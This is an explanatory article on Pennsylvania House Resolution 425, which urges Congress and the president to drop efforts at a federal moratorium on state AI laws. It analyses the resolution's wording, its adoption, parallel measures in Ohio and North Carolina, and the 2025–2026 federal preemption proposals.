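# Pennsylvania House Resolution 425 and the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

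## What the resolution says

House Resolution 425 (HR 425) opposes a federal ban on state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). In it, the Pennsylvania House of Representatives urges the US Congress to stop working on such a ban, and urges President Donald Trump and the Justice Department to stop threatening states that pass AI laws. Representative Jim Haddock, a Democrat from Luzerne and Lackawanna counties, introduced it on March 5, 2026. A House committee approved it on April 29, and the full House adopted it on September 30, according to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *News Center* (2026).

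Haddock had six co-sponsors: Joseph Ciresi, Christopher Pielli, Carol Hill-Evans, Benjamin Waxman, Nikki Rivera and Arvind Venkat. *Proposed Pennsylvania House Legislation HR425*, a page from FOAC, a gun owners' group that tracks state bills, lists all seven sponsors as Democrats. Ciresi chairs the House Communications and Technology Committee, which handled the resolution.

State legislatures make law for their own states, alongside the federal law that Congress makes for the whole country. Pennsylvania's legislature, the General Assembly, has a House of 203 members and a Senate of 50. A bill normally needs the approval of both chambers and the governor's signature to become law. HR 425 is a simple resolution, a statement that only one chamber votes on. It does not make law or go to the governor. For example, the legislative tracking site Open States lists no Senate step for an unrelated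 Pennsylvania House resolution from 2025, which went from committee to adoption by the House.

Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. In the dispute over HR 425, a moratorium is a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not federal rules replace them. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on executive orders, and an order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

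In 2025 Congress twice considered barring state AI laws. The US House passed a ten-year ban in May as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. Later that year supporters tried to add a moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, but failed, as the sponsor of a similar Ohio measure noted in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. C. R. No. 31*. Trump then signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, but six months later more and more states were regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

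### The recitals

Like most resolutions, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Resolution No. 425* (2026) consists of recitals, which begin with "Whereas" and give the sponsors' reasons, and resolving clauses, which set out what the House declares and asks. The version Haddock introduced, Printer's No. 2969 (the legislature gives each printed version of a measure its own number), has twelve recitals.

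Three of them concern the benefits of AI. The sponsors say AI has high potential in health care, finance, energy, legal services and other sectors, and they call Pennsylvania "a key state" for its development because of its academic programs and robotics research. They add that responsible development can raise economic growth, make government more efficient and reduce human error. The sponsors wanted Pennsylvania to build AI as well as have power over it.

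A single recital lists the harms of AI as bias and discrimination, job displacement, cybercrime, misinformation, environmental harms, theft of intellectual property, threats to civil liberties, and a lack of transparency where AI helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The drafting is loose, since a literal reading has AI posing threats "to" bias and job displacement as well as to civil liberties. Nearly all of the listed harms are consumer, worker and civil rights problems of the kind that state governments already handle. The recital does not mention AI systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon, which are the usual subjects of proposals to regulate the most powerful models.

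The sponsors then cite existing Pennsylvania laws on three subjects: deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), manipulated intimate material made without the subject's consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These laws cover a narrow group of harmful uses and do not address hiring, housing or health care, which the sponsors had just listed among their worries. In a further recital, the sponsors state that Pennsylvania "needs to be able to enact laws" against threats that keep changing. Their case therefore rests at least as much on laws the state might pass later as on those it had in March 2026.

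Two recitals then describe the federal actions that prompted the resolution. In one, the sponsors write that provisions proposed for the budget bill, "commonly referred to as the 'Big Beautiful Bill'", and the National Defense Authorization Act "would have preempted" state and local AI laws. In the other, they cite the December 2025 executive order's plans for an AI litigation task force, legal challenges to state AI laws, and restrictions on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which gives states federal funds to extend internet service.

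The last three recitals contain the claims about federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states. According to the first, "this unprecedented Federal preemption" undermines Pennsylvania's ability to respond quickly to new harms and violates "the principle of cooperative federalism", the idea that federal and state governments should share the work of governing a field. The present tense was wrong in March 2026, when Haddock introduced HR 425, because Congress had dropped both bans and the executive order directed federal agencies to work against state laws without voiding any of them. The sentence does work as a warning about what the federal government was trying to do.

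The sponsors are more careful about national rules, writing only that a "one-size-fits-all national approach" to AI "may fail" to reflect the needs, values and priorities of different places. They end by claiming that several states, including Pennsylvania, have bipartisan agreement that states must keep their right to make AI law.

There is decent evidence for that agreement among Pennsylvania's state officials. In 2025 Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican, and Nick Miller, a Democrat, who together chair the state Senate's technology committee, asked Pennsylvania's members of Congress to reconsider the ten-year ban. In their letter, included in Pennycuick's *Sens. Pennycuick and Miller Call on Congress to Remove AI Regulation Ban*, they argue that state legislatures are often the first to confront new risks. Government Technology reported that 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, including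 30 Pennsylvanians, signed another letter against the ban. The state's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined 36 attorneys general in opposing the later attempt, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins Coalition Objecting to Federal Moratorium on State Regulation* (2025).

The agreement seems weaker elsewhere. WITF's *Pa officials demand Congress remove AI regulation ban* (2025) reported that all of Pennsylvania's Republicans in the US House voted for the budget bill that contained the ban, although a vote on a bill of more than 1,000 pages is weak evidence of anyone's view on AI. HR 425 had no Republican sponsors and cleared its committee by only 14 votes to 12, according to *Last Week in the Legislature*, a bulletin from PA Chamber, the state's largest business association. A Republican legislator could dislike a federal moratorium and also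 dislike a resolution that rebukes a president of the same party.

### The five numbered clauses

The resolving part opens with a clause that repeats the resolution's long title. In it, the House urges Congress to suspend "any and all efforts" to pass a moratorium on state-level AI regulation. The House also recognizes AI's benefits and risks, acknowledges that state regulation matters, and reaffirms the General Assembly's authority to protect Pennsylvanians through legislation. Five numbered clauses follow.

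Clause 1 is a declaration and contains no request. The House affirms the General Assembly's "sovereign right and constitutional responsibility" to legislate in the interest of residents, including on AI. The House alone makes this claim for both chambers, because the Senate does not vote on House resolutions.

In clause 2, the House urges Congress to "withdraw, amend or oppose" any federal bill that would put a "blanket moratorium" on state or local AI rules. The word "local" extends the protection to cities and counties, which the opening clause leaves out. But the word "amend" weakens the request, since it implies that Congress could fix an objectionable bill instead of dropping it.

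In Clause 3, the House urges the president and the Justice Department to stop threatening legal action against state AI laws and to stop threatening to withhold broadband funding from states that regulate AI. It does not ask Trump to revoke the December 2025 executive order, the source of both threats, or mention the Commerce Department, which runs BEAD. Read strictly, the clause does not cover a lawsuit that the government has already filed, though nobody would take the House to approve of one.

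Clause 4 calls on Pennsylvania's 17 representatives and two senators in Congress to push for a set of rules that "respects state authority", encourages innovation and protects the public. This is the only positive proposal in HR 425, and it does not specify what the rules should contain or which agency should enforce them. Because the clause is addressed to members of Congress, it probably means federal rules.

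Clause 5 instructs the chief clerk of the Pennsylvania House, who keeps its records, to send copies of the resolution to the White House, the president of the US Senate, the speaker of the US House and every member of Congress from Pennsylvania. The list does not include the Justice Department, even though clause 3 is partly meant for it.

### What the wording leaves open

The clauses of HR 425 differ on how much federal action the House opposes. In the opening clause, the House opposes "a moratorium" without qualification, while in clause 2 it opposes a "blanket moratorium". The resolution does not define "blanket", "moratorium" or AI. "Blanket" could mean that the ban covers every kind of state AI law, with no exceptions for areas such as child safety. It could also mean that no federal rules would replace the state laws. The 2025 budget provision fits both meanings. As WITF quoted it,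 the provision would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, and Congress offered no national code in exchange.

It is less clear whether HR 425 opposes a bipartisan plan proposed in the US House in June 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the plan, which combines a federal AI framework with three years of preemption. Under the opening clause of HR 425, the plan looks like another moratorium, which the Pennsylvania House opposes. Under clause 2, a defender could reply that three years of preemption with federal rules is not a blanket ban. Clause 4 does not settle the question, because supporters could say that short, temporary preemption respects state authority, and opponents could say that preemption never does.

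The Ohio measure leaves less room for this argument because its title calls on Congress to reject "any moratorium" on state AI laws. HR 425's supporters have tended to describe the resolution in similarly broad terms. On the day of the committee vote, the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *Committee advances legislation to inform the public on safe AI use* presented it as a call to suspend efforts to impose "a moratorium", without the word "blanket". The caucus's September release, which Targeted News Service reposted, also left the word out. The broader reading is therefore probably closer to what the sponsors meant, and "blanket" may only be emphasis, but a member of Congress looking for a compromise would still pick out that word.

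None of the five clauses objects to federal AI rules as such. HR 425 is compatible with a federal floor, meaning minimum rules that states may exceed. It is less clear whether the resolution opposes a permanent federal ceiling, which would forbid stricter state rules. Such a ceiling would restrict states for longer than any moratorium, but it is not strictly a moratorium. The best argument against it in HR 425 is the phrase "respects state authority" in clause 4.

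The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry, the resolution's main business opponent, read it differently. Riggleman (2026) wrote in the Chamber's memo to the committee, *Oppose H.R 425*, that HR 425 "endorses a state-by-state approach" in place of clear national standards. The text partly supports this reading, since the recital about a "one-size-fits-all national approach" shows distrust of uniform rules and the House never asks for national standards. But the sponsors wrote that such an approach "may fail", which stops short of rejecting it, and clause 4 would make little sense if they wanted Congress to stay out of AI altogether.

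In the caucus release of April 29, Ciresi complained that the federal government "has abandoned efforts to regulate the technology" while overriding the states, which would leave neither federal nor state rules. In the autumn, Ciresi's committee also dealt with HR 637, a resolution urging Congress to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The House calendar on the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *SECOND CONSIDERATION* page lists it with the date October 15, 2026. A member could consistently vote for both resolutions, as long as the federal rules left room for Pennsylvania's.

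## What became of the resolution and what force it could have

HR 425 took almost seven months to get through the Pennsylvania House. The House referred it to the Communications and Technology Committee on March 9, 2026, four days after Haddock introduced it, according to the General Assembly's official print. On April 29 the committee approved it and sent it to the full House, which did not have to vote on it. HR 425 waited there for five months, including a long summer break, before the vote on September 30.

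### The committee vote

The committee split along party lines, with Democrats supporting HR 425 and Republicans opposing it, according to the Altoona Mirror's *House committee OKs AI campaign* (2026). Haddock argued that states must be free to set standards for responsible AI use. He said that Congress had not taken up AI legislation and that Trump's executive order would penalize states that passed their own AI laws. Gary Day, a Republican from Lehigh County, opposed the resolution, arguing that Washington should get the first chance to deal with such a fast-changing technology. The Pennsylvania Chamber also opposed it in a memo that Riggleman sent to the committee on behalf of nearly 12,000 member companies.

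Day's argument is stronger if federal rules are on the way. The White House gave Congress a blueprint for AI legislation in March, but by August no federal framework had made it out of committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Congress's lack of progress between the committee vote and the floor vote therefore favored Haddock, though Day could fairly reply that five months is not long for Congress to write rules for a whole industry.

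### The floor vote

The main evidence that the House adopted HR 425 is a House Democratic Caucus release dated September 30, reposted by Targeted News Service, which announced that the House had "today approved" Haddock's resolution. The caucus should know what its own chamber did, but it had misreported the committee's April meeting. Its April 29 release said the committee had reported three measures, including House Bill 95, which would require advertisers to disclose AI-generated content. According to the Altoona Mirror, the committee postponed its vote on that bill. *Committee advances legislation to set guardrails on AI in healthcare*, a later Pennsylvania House release, confirms that the committee approved it on May 5. The caucus may have written the April release before the meeting.

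Other records fit the September announcement better. The House returned on September 28 after two and a half months without votes, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). On September 29 the House calendar, which the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus posts online, listed an amendment to HR 425 from Jason Ortitay, the committee's senior Republican. Members rarely propose amendments to a resolution unless they expect a vote on it.

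HR 425 is also missing from the House calendars of late October, November and early December. That alone is weak evidence of adoption, because a resolution leaves the calendar whether the House adopts it or sets it aside. But HR 621, an appeal to Congress about defense manufacturing that drew an amendment on the same day as HR 425, was still on the calendar after the House's November votes. Together, the records make it very likely that the House adopted HR 425 on September 30.

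The calendar shows that Ortitay filed an amendment, but not whether the House agreed to it. If it did, the adopted text differs from the version Haddock introduced. The caucus described the adopted resolution in almost the same words as the original title, so the main request to Congress survived either way.

Democrats held 103 of the 203 House seats that week, so they could have adopted HR 425 without any Republican votes. The policy tracking site that published PRIA's *PA HR425* (2026) has no roll call for the resolution, so the committee vote remains the best guide to how the parties divided.

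Bill tracking sites may give the impression that HR 425 died in the spring. The histories on PRIA and in FastDemocracy's *HR 425* (2026) both stop on April 29. PRIA labels the resolution "In Committee", which was already out of date that day. FastDemocracy also calls it a "House Bill" and shows empty boxes for Senate passage and becoming law, two steps that a simple resolution never takes.

### How a resolution can die without a vote

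Many Pennsylvania resolutions clear committee but then receive no further action. The House can table a measure, setting it aside without a vote on its substance, and House Rule 71 is one way to do this. For example, the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus calendar shows that on October 20, 2026, the House used Rule 71 to table HR 520, a resolution recognizing September 27 as Gold Star Mother's Day. HR 520 had 35 co-sponsors and no obvious opposition, but the day it recognized had passed three weeks earlier. Tabling is therefore poor evidence that members disliked a resolution.

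The House also tabled an earlier resolution from Ciresi's committee, HR 81, on AI and copyright. The committee reported it on April 24, 2025, and the House tabled it on June 11. The vote on HR 425 took more than three times as long to come.

Under the state constitution, each General Assembly lasts for the two-year term of its representatives, and a new term begins on December 1 after each election. Any bill or resolution not finished by then lapses, and a sponsor who still wants it has to reintroduce it. HR 621 apparently lapsed this way at the end of November 2026, as did HR 637, the resolution on frontier models.

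The House adopted HR 425 two months before this deadline. A simple resolution is complete once the chamber adopts it, so the end of the session did not undo it. But it records the opinion of the House that sat in 2025 and 2026. The House elected in November 2026 may disagree, and it would need a new resolution to repeat or withdraw that opinion.

### What adoption did

Adopting HR 425 created almost no legal duties. The chief clerk had to send out copies, but the recipients do not have to reply, hold a hearing or vote in any particular way. The resolution would not keep any Pennsylvania AI law in force if Congress passed a moratorium, or give the state a defense if the Justice Department sued. It also does not bind Pennsylvania's own officials. The governor could still accept federal conditions on broadband money, and the attorney general could still decline to fight them in court.

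On September 28, two days before the vote on HR 425, the House passed a bill to protect children who use AI companion chatbots. The House was trying to use the authority to regulate AI that it merely asserted in HR 425. Unlike the resolution, the bill would have legal force if enacted. It would allow fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation, and the state attorney general would enforce it, the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported. The bill still needed the Senate and the governor to become law.

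Both chambers adopt a concurrent resolution, so it expresses the position of the whole legislature, but an appeal to Congress in this form still binds nobody. In Pennsylvania, a resolution's number doesn't show whether it is concurrent, because some measures with an "HR" number also go to the Senate. One of these, HR 25, passed the House by 142 votes to 61 in April 2025, which required dozens of Republican votes. A Senate committee approved it in May, but the full Senate tabled it in June, according to LegiPlex's *Pennsylvania House Bill HR25* (2025).

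Haddock avoided that risk by keeping HR 425 in one chamber. Republicans control the state Senate, making Pennsylvania one of only three states with a divided legislature. A concurrent resolution would have carried more weight in Washington, because a Republican member of Congress could not have attributed it to Democrats alone. It might also have won some Republican support, since Pennycuick had signed a letter against the 2025 ban. But it could easily have been tabled like HR 25, leaving Pennsylvania with nothing to send Congress.

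Some simple resolutions have practical effects because a chamber can use them to assign work to the legislature's staff. On October 21 the House voted 118 to 85 to have the Joint State Government Commission, the legislature's research agency, study how driverless vehicles affect safety and the workforce, according to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus calendar. Such work can lead to legislation. After a commission report on AI recommended a campaign to educate the public about the technology, Ciresi and Ortitay sponsored a bill to create one. HR 425 orders no study or report and instructs only the chief clerk.

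HR 425 belongs to an old tradition of appeals to Congress, often called memorials, which Congress usually refers to a committee and is free to ignore. State legislatures can force Congress to act only under Article V of the US Constitution, which requires Congress to call a convention to propose constitutional amendments if two-thirds of the legislatures apply for one. HR 425 is not such an application.

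HR 425 can have only political influence. Members of Congress who already oppose preemption can cite it as evidence of what Pennsylvania wants, and state officials can cite it when they lobby. It seems much less useful for changing minds. Supporters of preemption in Pennsylvania's delegation are mostly Republicans, who have little to fear from a statement that state House Democrats could adopt on their own.

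### Similar resolutions in Ohio and North Carolina

Legislators in at least two other states proposed similar appeals in 2026, but neither state had adopted one by late spring. In Ohio, Representative Christine Cockley introduced House Concurrent Resolution 31 on February 4, a month before Haddock introduced HR 425. LegiList's *Urge Congress to reject any moratorium on state AI laws* (2026) shows no further action on it. A similar proposal in the Ohio Senate had also not left committee.

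In North Carolina, four representatives were the main sponsors of House Resolution 1177, which the state House sent to its rules committee on May 4. The North Carolina General Assembly (2026) lists the resolution as having "Passed 1st Reading" that day, which means only that the chamber formally received it. The legislature had recorded no votes on it.

The requests in the three measures differ, and Ohio's is at least as broad as Pennsylvania's. In the Ohio resolution, Cockley relied on the Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Haddock and the other Pennsylvania sponsors appealed to "cooperative federalism", a principle of good government that courts could not enforce. Cockley also chose a more ambitious form, a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must adopt.

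The North Carolina General Assembly's *House Resolution 1177* (2026) asks for less than HR 425. It urges Congress to preserve the state's authority over AI "in matters related to consumer protection" and to oppose moratoria that would keep states from enforcing "existing laws". Its first recital concerns fraud, price gouging and deceptive trade practices, which states policed long before AI. A legislator could vote for this resolution and still accept a federal ban on new laws written specifically for AI. That position is harder to reconcile with HR 425, whose sponsors also wanted to protect laws that Pennsylvania had not yet passed.

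HR 1177 made a narrower request that should have been easier for conservatives to support, but it did not get out of committee. Party control probably explains most of the difference between the states. Democrats run the Pennsylvania House, while Republicans run both chambers in Ohio and North Carolina. Still, many measures die in committee because nobody makes them a priority, so the lack of a vote does not show that most legislators in those states favored a moratorium.

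### The claim of bipartisan agreement

No Republican sponsored HR 425 or voted for it in committee, so the resolution itself did not attract bipartisan agreement. The sponsors have a better case for what the last recital claims, which is bipartisan agreement on the states' right to make AI law.

Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, gives the moratorium's opponents their strongest support. On May 16, 2025, he and 39 other state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ten-year ban. They called it "irresponsible" and warned that it would "directly harm" consumers, WITF reported. In November he signed a second letter, this one against adding a moratorium to the defense bill. His office presented the issue largely as one of protecting children and others from criminals who could exploit them online.

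Sunday had reasons to oppose the moratorium that had little to do with party. Attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, and a moratorium would have taken away some of their power to do so. This helps explain his opposition and may make it more durable, but it also means he may not be typical of Pennsylvania Republicans.

The legislators' letters are weaker evidence, partly because signing a joint letter is easier than casting a recorded vote against one's own party. Only 30 of the General Assembly's 253 members signed the national letter from state lawmakers. Pennycuick and Miller's joint letter counts for more than two ordinary signatures because they lead the committee that handles the subject.

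The voting record on AI bills gives the sponsors more support. All 103 House Democrats and 30 Republicans voted for the chatbot bill, while the other 70 Republicans opposed it. Ortitay worried that the bill would make companies collect more information about everyone, including children, but still called it "an important start". The committee that split over HR 425 unanimously approved the AI education campaign the same day. The campaign would not regulate anybody, so that vote is weak evidence of support for state regulation. The chatbot vote is much better evidence, because almost a third of House Republicans voted for Pennsylvania to impose new legal duties on AI companies.

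Pennsylvania's Republicans in the US House voted for the budget bill that contained the ban, but the US Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Both of Pennsylvania's senators, Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat John Fetterman, voted with the majority.

Timing may explain part of the conflict between the letters and the committee vote. Republicans signed the letters in 2025, before Trump issued the executive order. By April 2026, a Republican who voted for HR 425 would also have been rebuking Trump in an election year. But Day's argument on the merits that Washington should act first suggests that loyalty to Trump was not the only motive.

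The recital is accurate if it means that officials of both parties have defended the states' power to regulate AI, but misleading if it suggests that the two parties in the Pennsylvania House agreed on what to tell Congress. The sponsors could have made their point more convincingly with a shorter resolution that opposed a ban and did not mention the president. North Carolina's sponsors tried roughly that approach, without success.

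### Whether such appeals influenced Congress

HR 425 had no part in the defeat of the two moratorium proposals in 2025, because Haddock introduced it months later. The Ohio and North Carolina resolutions also came too late to affect them. HR 425 cannot be credited with the lack of a moratorium in the autumn of 2026 either, since AI legislation had stalled in Congress before the Pennsylvania House voted.

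The letters that attorneys general sent in 2025 are more likely than the resolution to have influenced Congress. They wrote in May, and the Senate removed the ten-year ban on July 1. They wrote again in late November, and Congress then left a moratorium out of the defense bill. This timing is what one would expect if the letters had an effect.

But the US House passed the ten-year ban on May 22, six days after the attorneys general sent their first letter. The Senate later voted the way they wanted. Even if the letter helped, something else must explain why the two chambers voted differently. Many people besides state officials also lobbied against the ban.

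Better evidence would be a member of Congress who changed position and cited an appeal from home as the reason. No one in Pennsylvania's delegation clearly did this. McCormick and Fetterman voted with 97 other senators, and it is very hard to tell from such a lopsided vote whether a letter from Harrisburg influenced them.

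## What a federal moratorium would have done

HR 425's sponsors gave two examples of a moratorium. The one that got further was a subsection of the budget bill that the US House passed in May 2025. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, reproduces the full wording in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). For ten years from the day the bill became law, no state or "political subdivision thereof", such as a city or county, could have enforced any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce".

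The U.S. House text would have barred states only from enforcing AI laws. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's print of HR 425 slightly overstates this by describing the federal proposals as preventing states from "enacting or enforcing" such laws. A legislature could still have passed new AI laws and kept its old ones on the books, but state officials could not have fined or sued anyone under them until 2035. The difference would have mattered little to companies, but more to a state that wanted a law ready when the ban ended.

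Even so, DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) notes that it was unclear whether states could punish violations from the ban years once that day came. It also notes uncertainty about private lawsuits. A consumer who sues a company is not a state, so the consumer could argue that the ban did not apply. The company could reply that a state court enforces a law whenever it orders someone to pay under it.

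### What counted as AI

The U.S. House took its definition of AI from a 2020 federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. It defined an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that works "in whole or in part" by using AI, so a hospital scanner with one AI component would have qualified.

The definition of an automated decision system was even broader. It covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace" a human decision. Many credit scores and tenant-screening scores fit this description, including some that use statistical methods much older than today's AI. The ban could therefore have applied to state rules that few people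 would call AI laws.

In *Policy analysis*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan uses privacy law as an example. Nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time, most with provisions specifically about automated decisions. On Zweifel-Keegan's reading, states would have had to stop enforcing those provisions but could have kept enforcing the rest. The moratorium would also have suspended laws written specifically for AI, such as Colorado's act on high-risk AI systems.

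### Which laws were exempt

The House exempted any provision of state law "to the extent that" breaking it carries a criminal penalty. States could still have prosecuted people who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material, for example. But many rules for businesses carry civil fines instead, and states could not have enforced those rules. A legislature might have made some of these civil violations minor crimes, but prosecutors would then have had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

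The moratorium's effect on general laws, which apply whether or not someone uses AI, is harder to determine. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the ban, said states would be free to use consumer protection laws against fraud and deception as long as those laws did not target AI. Zweifel-Keegan read the committee's version similarly. On that reading, a state could enforce a law against hiring discrimination whether the employer used software or a human recruiter.

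The House text does not clearly exempt generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. Apart from the criminal exemption, it lists three conditions joined by "and", so a law apparently had to meet all of them to be exempt. One condition is that the law's "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed its adoption by streamlining procedures. Another allows requirements on AI that come from a generally applicable law and treat comparable non-AI systems the same way. The last limits fees and bonds. An ordinary fraud law does not speed the adoption of AI, so on a literal reading it would not be exempt.

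Obernolte's interpretation still seems the better one. If only laws that promote AI could qualify, the reference to generally applicable laws would have almost no effect. A state could also argue that its fraud law does not regulate AI and so needs no exemption. But companies facing a state lawsuit would have had good reason to argue for the literal reading, and the courts could have taken years to settle the question.

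### How the text changed before the House vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by 29 to 24 on May 14, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee*. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, had tried to remove the ban, calling it a "giveaway to big tech". The committee's version covered any state law "regulating" AI and had no criminal exemption.

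Republicans added that exemption before the floor vote. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The phrases "limiting, restricting" and "entered into interstate commerce" were also new. The reference to interstate commerce probably did little to narrow the moratorium, since most commercial AI products cross state lines. It might have protected a state's rules for software that its own agencies built and used, a point Zweifel-Keegan had found unclear in the committee's version.

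The House Budget Committee voted down the whole bill on May 16, but Republican leaders revived it, and the House passed it on May 22 by 215 to 214. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had tried to remove the moratorium, but the Rules Committee blocked her. The full House therefore never voted on the moratorium by itself, and taxes and spending drew far more attention than it did.

### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

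Republicans had put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, without the 60 votes that most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule lets senators object to provisions that have little to do with the budget. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats.

The House had attached its ban to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Obernolte called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. He overstated the connection, because a federal department can buy software even if states such as Colorado regulate hiring algorithms.

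On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee released a version that tied the ten-year ban more directly to federal money. States that received funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program, would have to observe the ban, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). A state could keep enforcing its AI laws by giving up the funds. On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's procedures, found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, probably in part because of the new link to federal spending.

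The procedural obstacle was gone, but the moratorium failed on its merits. Senate Republicans revised it again at the end of June, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some Republicans had objected from the start. Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said in May that "we can't call for a moratorium" until Congress passed a preemptive law.

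Blackburn objected to displacing state laws before federal ones existed, which left room for preemption later. The 99 to 1 vote shows that almost no senator would insist on this moratorium in this bill. For the same reason, it is not evidence that 99 senators wanted states to have a permanent right to regulate AI.

### The attempt in the defense bill

Supporters tried again within five months. On November 19, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting language to block enforcement. The defense bill was an attractive place for this language because Congress passes one every year, which makes it hard for opponents to defeat the bill over a single provision.

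Republicans then dropped the language, and neither chamber voted on it. Some had wanted a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud, and the White House was considering a weaker form of preemption, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The defense proposal was still changing when it failed, whereas the budget provision had a fixed text that passed one chamber. HR 425's sponsors mention the two bills together, as though both "would have preempted" state laws to the same extent.

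### Four ways to limit state laws

People on both sides have used "moratorium" and "preemption" loosely, but Congress could restrict state AI laws in at least four ways, with very different results. It could ban state laws without replacing them. It could set national rules as a ceiling, which would block stricter state laws, or as a floor, which would allow them. It could also leave state laws in place and withhold money from states that enforce them.

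Suppose a state passes a law on hiring software. Employers that use AI to rank job applicants must tell the applicants, and developers must test the AI model for racial and gender bias before releasing it. The state attorney general can seek a civil fine of $10,000 for each violation. Suppose also that Congress's national rules require employers to give notice but do not require developers to test anything.

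| Federal design | Employers' duty to give notice | Developers' duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with no federal rules | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| Federal ceiling | Federal duty applies in every state | Void |
| Federal floor | Federal duty applies in every state | State duty remains in force |
| Money withheld | State duty remains, at a cost to the state | State duty remains, at a cost to the state |

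The moratorium would have left applicants with the least protection. They could still have sued under general discrimination law if courts accepted Obernolte's reading, but they might never have learned that software had rejected them.

Under a federal ceiling, applicants in this state lose the bias test, but applicants in states that had no law get notice. Whether a ceiling protects more people overall depends on how strong the federal rule is and how many states would have gone further. Under a federal floor, no one loses protection, but a developer that sells nationwide still has to follow each state's additional rules, which is what businesses most want to avoid.

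Withholding money is the hardest design to assess because its effect depends on the state. A rich state with good internet service could refuse the money and keep its law on AI in hiring. A poorer or more rural state might stop enforcing the same law even though no court had ruled against it.

Congress can also combine these designs, as the Senate's June 2025 version did by using broadband money to impose a ban with no federal rules. Congress can put a time limit on any of them, although it sometimes extends or removes such limits later. Supporters of an AI moratorium often point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress repeatedly extended it and made it permanent in 2016.

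### The White House blueprint of March 2026

After the two defeats, supporters of preemption stopped proposing to ban state AI laws without setting a national standard. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a blueprint for a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House recommended that states keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, their zoning power over AI facilities, and control over how their own agencies use AI. But it opposed state regulation of AI development, which it considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

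The blueprint proposed a federal ceiling with exceptions. In the hiring example, the requirement that developers test for bias would be preempted because it regulates development. The employers' duty to give notice might survive, depending on who decides which burdens are "undue". The blueprint was a set of recommendations, so only a bill could settle such details.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

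Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, supplied much of that detail in June. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would stop states from establishing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. This goes further than the 2025 proposal, which would have banned only enforcement. The draft is otherwise much narrower. It would leave in place general laws, existing remedies under state common law, and rules on how people deploy and use AI. The preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

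In exchange, federal law would require the most advanced AI developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and submit to independent audits. State attorneys general could help enforce these rules. The audit system would also expire after three years, so unless Congress acted, federal audits would end when states regained their powers.

Under the draft, states would lose the power to regulate the development of "any" AI model, but the federal safety duties would apply only to developers of frontier models, which the draft defines by the huge amount of computing power used to train them. For smaller models, including most specialized hiring software, the draft would remove state rules on development without replacing them with comparable federal ones. That part of the draft works like the 2025 ban, but would last three years instead of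 ten.

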